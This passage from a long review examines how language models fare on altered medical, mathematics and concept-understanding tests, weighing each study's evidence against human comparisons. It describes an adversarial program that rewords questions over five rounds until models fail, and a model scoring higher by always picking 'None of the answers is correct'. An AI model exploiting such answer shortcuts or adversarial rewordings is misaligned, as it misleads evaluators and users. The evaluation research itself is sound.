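- an instruction to select the three wrong options
- "None of the provided options" in place of the right answer
- no options at all, so that the model had to write its own answer

GPT-5-mini, the best of the models, got 64.1% of the questions right when the right answer was missing and between 80.8% and 90.6% in the other formats. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. Changing only the layout therefore made fairly little difference to these models, and the large drop came from removing the right answer, as Bedi and colleagues had done.

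Cocchieri and colleagues emphasise a different figure, the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven formats. For GPT-5-mini this was 58.0%, well below its average of 84.4%, but it could not have been higher than 64.1%, the model's score in its worst format. Most of the gap comes from the format in which the right answer is missing. Again, no people took the test.

Two features of the experiment may also make the models look less reliable than they are. The models answered each question only once per format, so some of the changed answers might have varied even if the format had stayed the same. To save money, the researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with little reasoning. The evidence against small models is stronger. Google's MedGemma-4B, which has extra medical training, averaged 52.1% but was right in every format on only 3.3% of the questions.

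In another experiment, the researchers removed the question and showed the three best models only the four possible answers. Random guessing would get 25% right, but the models typically got 40% to 50%. They may have used differences in wording between right and wrong answers, or remembered the published questions. Experienced exam-takers might also do better than chance, but nobody has measured by how much. A test-taker who knows nothing about the patient should not be able to do this well, and part of a model's ordinary score may come from the same wording cues or remembered questions.

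### Harder versions of the Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues made larger changes to the exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Their collection has over 38,000 questions, and they were able to alter 68% of them. Some of the original questions list numbered statements and offer combinations as answers, such as "1 and 3". The altered versions omit these combinations, so the test-taker has to name every correct statement and no others. In other questions, they removed options such as "C and D are correct", replaced the right answer with "None of the answers is correct", or removed all the options.

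The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, the best of 21 models, fell from 77.3% to 47.0% on the altered questions that still had options or statements to choose from. It scored 63.1% on questions without options. Another language model graded those answers, and its judgments agreed substantially, though not completely, with those of medical experts.

These alterations make the exam harder. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but five statements can be combined into 31 different answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Human candidates would lose marks too, though perhaps fewer. The study's six medical experts graded the models' answers but did not take the altered exam. Lasik and colleagues conclude that ordinary exam scores do not reliably reflect medical competence, which may be true, but lower scores on a harder exam are weak evidence for it.

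One model, Microsoft's MediPhi-Instruct, scored 3.8 percentage points higher on the altered Polish-language exams than on the originals because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct". That was the right answer to every altered question, so a model could pass without knowing any medicine by always choosing it. LLaMA2 probably gained from a similar tendency on the faux pas test.

The Polish study partly addressed contamination. The researchers used a quiz method to estimate how many questions from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams each of six models had seen. For Qwen3.5-35B, for example, the estimate was about 9% for 2015 and 10% for 2026. If models had memorised the exams, the estimates should have been much lower for the newest one. The researchers also searched the web and found few questions from the medical finals and none from the specialist exams. Memorisation therefore probably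 does not explain most of the models' success on the original questions.

Neither this study nor the one by Bedi and colleagues, which tested models from 2024 and early 2025, included the leading commercial models. DeepSeek-R1's small drop in accuracy suggests that stronger reasoning helps with missing answers, but the evidence so far doesn't show how the newest models would do.

### Rewording until the model fails

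*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest failure rate. The researchers used a program to alter MedQA questions that a model had answered correctly. The program made changes for up to five rounds, basing each one on the model's previous answers. The median model then got 94% of these questions wrong, and the most robust model, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

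An ordinary rewording would cause mistakes less often than these rates suggest. If a single attempt succeeded 43% of the time, five independent attempts would succeed at least once in 94% of cases. The same problem arose with the distracting sentences in the reading tests. Pan and colleagues did not report a search of this kind against doctors. Their result shows that someone trying to mislead these models will usually succeed, which matters for a system that gives medical advice to the public.

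### Working through a case in stages

Exam questions usually supply all the relevant findings at once. In practice, a doctor often starts with little more than a complaint, lists the conditions that might explain it (a *differential diagnosis*), and then orders tests to shorten the list. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 29 cases that follow this order. The cases came from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work.

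When given all the information, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. But the models often failed over 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. In Rao and colleagues' interpretation, doctors keep several possibilities open and gradually refine their list, whereas models settle on a single answer too early.

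The 80% failure rate depends heavily on the scoring. Each question offered a set of conditions, and a model failed unless it chose all the right ones and none of the wrong ones. This makes a long list easier to fail than a single diagnosis. Someone who judged each of ten conditions correctly 85% of the time would fail 80% of such questions. By the paper's separate measure of accuracy, the models did only about 21 percentage points worse on differential diagnoses than on final ones.

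By contrast, *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide by and for hospital doctors, recommends language models for drawing up differential diagnoses, particularly when a doctor is stuck on a complex case. The two views are compatible, because a list with one unnecessary condition would fail in Rao and colleagues' study but could still remind a doctor of something rare. Whether the extra condition does harm depends on how the doctor uses the list.

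No doctors answered the 29 cases under the same rules, so the study supports a claim about which questions are harder for models, but not the claim that doctors would do better. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings and web search off, so the study did not test the models at their best. On the other hand, Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes that the researchers could not fully rule out that the models had seen the cases before.

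### What happens when patients use the models

The studies so far have tested models on their own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the person who needs it. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about situations at home, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

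The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ about their scenario. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

When the models answered the same questions without a user, given the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

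| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user, after the conversation | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people with models. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

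The fall from the first row to the second has at least two causes. First, users left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of these the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Second, the models made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

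Communication also failed in the other direction, from model to user. The fall from the second row to the third occurs because users often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. The users weren't entirely at fault, because the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of the suggestions were right. A model gets credit if its list includes one relevant condition, but the user has to work out which one it is. Of the conditions users finally named, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than the models' suggestions.

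The models themselves accounted for more of the errors in choosing a course of action. On their own, they chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice. People who used the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well users did with the same model and scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. When another language model played the patient in place of the users, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases,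 but its results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult either.

The study had no group that talked to a doctor, so we don't know how people would have done with one. Doctors are trained to ask about symptoms that patients don't think to mention, which is one of the skills that written exams don't test. Users with medical knowledge might still have trouble, though. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

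The study appeared in February 2026, but the conversations took place between August and October 2024. None of the three models was a reasoning model, and much stronger models have since replaced them. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes of their own and may be better at asking for missing information. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher exam scores will lead to better results for users. Repeating the experiment with a current model would not be especially expensive, since they paid each participant £2.25.

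## School and competition mathematics

Researchers have rarely repeated the altered medical exams on newer models. They have altered mathematics problems in several ways and tested more than one generation of models on them, so mathematics is better for finding out whether such failures shrink as models improve.

Overall scores have risen. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for people under 20, with six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024, a Google system solved four of the problems, enough for a silver medal. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026). The companies say that the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's solutions, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own.

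The first perfect scores came in July 2026 from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants took the exam, and that Xiaohongshu said it had sent its model's solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores of 42 points for four more models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. But Jurnalul notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those solutions, so these scores are less certain, especially the one for Anthropic's own model.

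FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors in 42% of the whole collection, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

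The Olympiad problems are new each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The organisers assume that contestants can already do school mathematics, so they don't test simple tasks such as adding up a shopping bill. Some language models with good scores on mathematics tests have had trouble with such sums.

### New problems of the same kind

For several years the standard test of school mathematics for language models was GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%, but the problems had been on the web for three years by then, so the models might have seen them in training.

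Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The researchers matched the new problems to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. They also gave both sets to people, which most altered-item studies do not do. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. Another 19 people tried to pick out one new problem among four old ones and succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

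The worst-affected models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most models from the French company Mistral did worse at nearly every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to show a larger drop, which suggests that they had partly memorised the problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop.

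People found the new problems no harder, so the drop can't come from their difficulty. A pupil who had seen the exam paper beforehand would show the same pattern, so the failure is not very different from a human one. The drop also doesn't mean that the affected models were only reciting answers, since Phi-2 lost 6% and still solved over half of the new problems.

### Changed names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template in 50 ways and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models.

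They also made some of the problems longer. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In a longer version, the rate drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes and bills over $10 get a 25% discount, so the same call costs $18.

Another set of problems includes extra clauses that make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

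| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two relevant clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

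The drops in the fourth column are weak evidence of non-human failure, because problems with more steps are harder for everyone. Mirzadeh and colleagues relied more on the other two kinds of change. They hypothesised that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce the steps of solutions in their training data.

### Were the small drops real?

Changing the names and numbers in the problems made little difference to the strongest models' scores. Weaker models' scores fell, but researchers disputed whether the losses were statistically significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argued that several of the reported differences were not. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the new scores with the score on the 100 original problems as if that score were exact. A score on only 100 questions can easily be off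 by three points or more, so a loss of four or five points could be due to chance.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be significant on these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who has understood a school problem will get it right every time, whatever the people in it are called, so chance should hardly affect the results. They found that models often solved a problem with some names and failed it with others. This is good evidence that the models were inconsistent, but not that they did worse on new versions than on the originals, as one would expect if they had memorised the originals.

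Most of the 25 models did better on the originals, but this could be because the new versions were slightly harder. All the models took the same 100 problems, so a small difference in difficulty would lower most of their scores together.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions contain larger numbers, which seems to have made the problems harder. They retested 20 of the models using a method that allows for some problems being harder than others, and only eight showed a significant drop. When they also allowed for the size of the numbers, four of those eight drops were no longer significant. The other models' scores may still have dropped by a few points, since a set based on 100 problems can easily miss a difference that small.

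Larger numbers don't fully explain the drop in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were right on the original test and 98.3% on the new versions. In problems with four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but it fell by eight. For a closely related Gemma model and for Mathstral, a Mistral model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues also found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

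So a few small models from 2024 probably depended on the familiar versions of these problems, but the experiment does not support a general conclusion about language models. Even so, *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) repeats the view that models have no true mathematical understanding and only match patterns.

### The smaller kiwis

The statistical criticism does not explain the effect of the irrelevant clauses. GPT-4o lost 32 points, far too many to be luck, and Długosz and colleagues left these items out of their study. Scores generally stayed about as low even when Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, although some weaker models improved a good deal.

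Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report testing people on the problems with irrelevant clauses. They assume that people very rarely make mistakes on such simple sums, but they were writing about ordinary sums. School word problems usually contain only the numbers needed, so a pupil might well think an extra number has to be used.

Some of the items are more confusing than the one about kiwis. In one, Liam buys 24 erasers at $6.75 each, ten notebooks at $11 each and some paper for $19. The question is how much he should pay now, assuming that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This is a bad mistake, but it would be rash to guess how many people would make it in an exam.

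*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 blog post, repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and suggests that much of the effect depends on how confusing the irrelevant clause is. Apple, where most of the original study's researchers worked, had not released the items with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. The drop was almost the same as in the original study.

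The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of the 945 clauses was truly irrelevant, and it accepted only 117. One accepted clause mentioned unpaid days that a worker had taken in February, when the question was about a later month. A rejected clause said that some goods had been on sale for €12 each the month before, which a reader might take as the price to use. On the 117 accepted problems, the models lost between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

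The blog post concludes that models use the extra information because a sensible person would not have mentioned it for no reason. This is plausible, and people make the same kind of inference when they assume that Lisa didn't know Jill's curtains were new. But using a language model as the auditor is a weakness. If language models share a tendency to see relevance where people see none, the auditor would reject exactly the clauses that reveal this tendency.

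A second audit, by Claude Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses and again found no clear drop, but it has the same weakness. Giving the rejected problems to people would be a better test. If most people ignore the €12 price, the models' failure is non-human after all and was still large in 2026. If people are often misled too, the problem lies mainly with the questions.

### When the usual method no longer works

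Changing a number in a problem leaves the method the same, so a model can pass by applying a memorised method. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, therefore made small changes that rule out the usual method. They started with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote two altered versions of each problem, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it doesn't. Both versions stay close to the original wording but change the answer.

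In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, have to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that these three were in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in ten of them the three are in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a particular order. The first presenter must have been sitting next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must also present second. If they are neighbours, this happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that all three had to sit together, but answered 1/12, as if the order didn't matter. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts.

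| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The top three are reasoning models, and the simple changes hardly affected them. MetaMath-13B, a small model trained for mathematics, is a clear case of memorisation. It solved 32% of the problems from MATH's published training data but only 7% of the versions with simple changes. On problems from MATH's test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the changed versions.

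All the models did much worse on the hard versions, but people might too. Huang and colleagues say these versions need deeper understanding and more difficult skills, and they report no human scores. The kind of mistake is more informative than the size of the drop. The researchers sampled 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems where it had solved an easier version, and attributed 40% to memorisation, such as applying the original method without checking whether it still worked. If that share is typical, o1-mini made memorisation errors on about 8% of the hard versions.

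The share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was lower, at 25%. Huang and colleagues expect memorisation to become the main obstacle as stronger models make fewer errors of other kinds. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more memorisation errors. Claude made nearly three times as many errors overall as o1-mini, so it may have made more of this kind too.

Showing the models the original problem and its solution first sometimes made them do worse on the hard version, because they missed the difference between the two. Students also answer the question they practised instead of the one they are asked, so a comparison with people is needed before calling this failure non-human.

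These models date from early 2025 or before. The Olympiad results since then are indirect evidence of improvement, because a model that forced familiar methods onto every problem would be unlikely to get full marks. But Olympiad problems are not written to look almost exactly like a well-known problem but need a different solution, so a model could do very well on them and still be misled by a problem written that way.

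### Trick questions about everyday life

SimpleBench contains over 200 multiple-choice questions that often look like arithmetic but depend on ordinary facts about objects or people. In one of its published examples, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan each minute while an egg is frying. The test-taker sees some of the numbers and an average, and has to work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The missing number is easy to calculate, but the ice has melted, so the answer is zero.

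SimpleBench's website reports that when the test appeared in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, compared with 83.7% for people. None of the 13 models initially tested matched the human score. The test's design partly explains the gap. Its questions were meant to be challenging for the models of the time and relatively easy for people, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*.

The gap then narrowed over about two years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 76.4%, and Claude Fable later reached 81.9%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by a browser company, lists scores from 8 September 2026 of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro and 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified, so it isn't certain that any model has passed the human score.

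It would not matter much if one had, because the human score comes from only nine people. According to Tabbit, each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. With so few, the true human average could easily be five points higher or lower, even before allowing for differences between people.

With only about one human answer per question, it is also impossible to tell whether models and people fail on the same questions. A person's wrong answer might mean that the question is difficult or that the person was careless. A model that always misses the same 36 questions would score about as well as nine people who each carelessly miss a different four.

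## Exam questions on concepts that models can define but not apply

A model whose answer leaves whole ice cubes in a hot frying pan could almost certainly explain, if asked, that ice melts. People who can explain a rule can usually apply it, so a teacher can check a pupil's understanding by asking for a definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this check works for language models. They also gave a formal condition for an exam written for people to be a valid test of a model.

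In one example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to supply the last word of the third line in a verse whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". Yet when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered correctly that it doesn't. A person who learned English only from books might define rhyme perfectly and still think that "cough" rhymes with "though", but they would also say so when asked directly. The researchers call a failure like GPT-4o's a *potemkin*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

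### Keystone sets

The framework treats a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules separate haiku from other poems. Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a fact, not a concept, because it doesn't sort anything.

Let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as poems and possible definitions. An *interpretation* is a function f that labels each text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, is correct. Let H be the set of interpretations that people can have, including mistaken ones, and L the set that language models can have.

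Nobody can check a student's answer on every text in X. Exams still work, according to Mancoridis and colleagues, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few consistent ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The examiner therefore needs only enough questions to rule out the mistakes that people make. A *keystone set* S is a smallest set of texts that does this. Formally, for every f in H, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*.

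Suppose people understand the word "haiku" in only three ways, and an examiner asks whether each of four poems is a haiku. The last row of this invented example shows a model's answers.

| Reading of "haiku" | Poem 1: 5-7-5, about snow | Poem 2: 5-8-5 | Poem 3: 6-5-6 | Poem 4: 5-7-5, about a kettle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | No | Yes | No | No |
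| Any three lines with 17 syllables in total | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model's | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Poem 1 is not enough by itself, because someone who only counts to 17 also gets it right. That person gets poem 3 wrong, but someone who believes in 5-8-5 gets it right. Poems 1 and 3 together are a keystone set, since only a person with the correct reading answers "yes" to poem 1 and "no" to poem 3. Poems 2 and 3, or poems 3 and 4, would work equally well for testing people. Asking about both poem 1 and poem 4 is redundant, because a person with any of the human readings would give the same answer to both.

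The model gets poems 1 and 3 right, so it passes. But it accepts a poem with eight syllables in its middle line and rejects a valid haiku about a kettle. Both errors are potemkins. If the examiner had happened to choose poems 2 and 3, the model would have failed.

Mancoridis and colleagues state the general result that keystone sets are a valid way to test language models if L = H. By definition, a keystone set rules out every wrong interpretation in H, and if L = H, models have no others. Psychologists call the corresponding condition measurement invariance. A single potemkin shows that the keystone set the model passed is not a valid test of its understanding.

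The condition L = H is stricter than necessary. It is enough for every interpretation in L to be in H, even if people also make mistakes that models never make. A particular keystone set can be valid even without this, as long as no wrong model interpretation agrees with f* on every question in the set. Poems 2 and 3 are a valid test of the invented model, although no person in the example shares its interpretation of "haiku". Because models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, examiners can no longer rely on their knowledge of human mistakes to choose questions, though some human exams may still be valid tests of models.

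Even when potemkins are common, a score still predicts results on similar questions, as o3's score on the ConceptARC puzzles did. Potemkins must be absent only if the score is used to infer that a model can use the concept in other ways, but that inference is usually the reason for setting an exam.

The framework doesn't account for careless mistakes. An interpretation gives each text one fixed answer, so a student who miscounts a line even once doesn't, strictly speaking, have the correct interpretation of "haiku". But people who understand a concept sometimes make mistakes when applying it. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a concept, and it matters how often models fail compared with how often people would.

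### Thirty-two concepts

To measure how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that a correct definition is a keystone by itself. Of the 32 concepts they chose, twelve are literary techniques, such as haiku and paradox, and eleven are psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already put into it). The other nine come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

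Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly, in three kinds of task:

- **Classification:** decide whether an example is a true instance of the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games that economics doctoral students had devised, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
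- **Generation:** write an instance that meets extra conditions. For a literary technique, the instance might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by filling the gap in an incomplete haiku.

The *potemkin rate* measures how often a model fails at such a task after defining the concept correctly.

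| Model | Classification (1 = chance) | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The classification column has a different scale from the other two. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for chance and 0 for a perfect score. The models in fact misclassified about 27% of the examples. That is what one would expect of a test-taker who knew the answer 45% of the time and flipped a coin for the rest. The rescaling is reasonable, but it makes classification look like the hardest task when it had the lowest share of wrong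 answers. (The version in the conference proceedings prints an overall classification rate of 0.44, but the seven models in its table average 0.55.)

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, was slightly better than the others at classification. But at editing, it did no better than Qwen2-VL, the weakest model overall, and clearly worse than DeepSeek-V3.

The printed examples are more striking than the averages. GPT-4o correctly stated the triangle inequality, the theorem that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. It then failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, although anything between 5 and 9 would have been correct. It also explained what an uncle is, then gave the wrong answer when asked whether a small family included an uncle and his nephew. It is hard to imagine a person who could give these explanations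 but not answer these questions.

### Models that grade their own answers

A model that fails to apply a definition might have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, like the person who believes in 5-8-5, or it might have no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of every concept. In a separate query, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. The person who believes in 5-8-5 would write bad haiku but still recognise them as haiku.

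GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. On game theory, Claude was slightly less consistent than chance. But o3-mini contradicted itself less than 2% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 2%, so not all models were this inconsistent, even in early 2025. Some of the contradictions may also be fairly ordinary, since writing a haiku and checking one are different skills, and human poets also reject lines they have written.

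The researchers then built an automatic test that could cover more subjects and needed no human judges. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them.
3. It also writes a version of each answer that contains a subtle error.
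4. In separate queries, the same model grades the answers as correct or incorrect.

The model should accept its own answers and reject the spoiled ones, and any grade that does otherwise counts as a potemkin. About 31% of the grades were potemkins, or 0.62 on the doubled scale. On that scale, the rates ranged from 0.36 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.86 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this figure is a lower bound. When a model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood the concept either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when grading, if the answer was right. A model that gives a wrong answer and then approves it has also misunderstood the concept, but the test doesn't count that case.

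In their own illustration, the mistake was in the grading. A Claude model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, and answered that they were third cousins. This is right, because their nearest shared ancestors are great-great-grandparents, but the model marked the answer wrong.

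As this example shows, the lower bound applies to mistakes in answering and grading combined. It doesn't establish how many wrong answers a user would get, since a model could in principle answer everything correctly and still grade badly. A grader that approved everything would also accept all its own answers and miss every error planted in the spoiled ones, which would give it a rate of 1 even if every original answer was right. The three models with rates above 0.8 may simply have been lenient graders. A model might also miss a deliberately subtle error even though it understands the concept.

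The results for o3-mini fit this doubt. It almost never disagreed with its own examples, yet its rate on the automatic test was 0.66, slightly above average. If both tests measured how well models had grasped the concepts, we would expect their results to agree more closely.

### Students who memorise definitions

Students also learn definitions by heart. Many people could recite that no player in a Nash equilibrium gains by changing strategy alone, and then fail to find an equilibrium in a table of payoffs. If so, a correct definition does not show that a person understands the concept, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it is making a mistake that people also make.

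Mancoridis and colleagues accept part of this. They write that we might not trust a student who can define the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then checked whether the model got ten further classification questions right, leaving out models that did no better than chance. The share of concepts that passed this check rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with the definition and four classifications.

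They call this gain modest, although the share more than doubled. Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is also as strict here as it was for the ten-grid ConceptARC puzzles. With the same error rate of one in twenty, a person would get all ten right about 60% of the time, so 0.60 is a fairer comparison for the models' 0.40 than 1. The remaining gap is much smaller than the one between 94.2% correct definitions and the failure rates in the main experiment.

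Suppose we add a fourth person to the haiku table, who thinks a haiku must also mention a season. This person accepts the 5-7-5 poem about snow but rejects the one about a kettle. Haiku traditionally do mention a season, but the benchmark defines them by syllables alone, so rejecting the kettle poem is a mistake. The fourth person still gets poems 1 and 3 right, so those poems are no longer a keystone set even for people. Identifying a keystone set requires a complete list of the ways people misunderstand the concept. For the 32 concepts in the benchmark, the researchers relied on their confidence that people who can define a concept understand it.

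### Would people have done better?

No group of people took the same tasks. The researchers recruited psychologists and economics students only to write and label the material. In response to the concern that the tasks might be too hard for people, they give examples that someone who understood the concept would not get wrong. Each example is convincing, but the researchers chose them to make this point, so they can't show how often people would fail on the other tasks.

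The results by subject suggest that this matters. The table gives the share of wrong answers, without doubling, averaged over the seven models.

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

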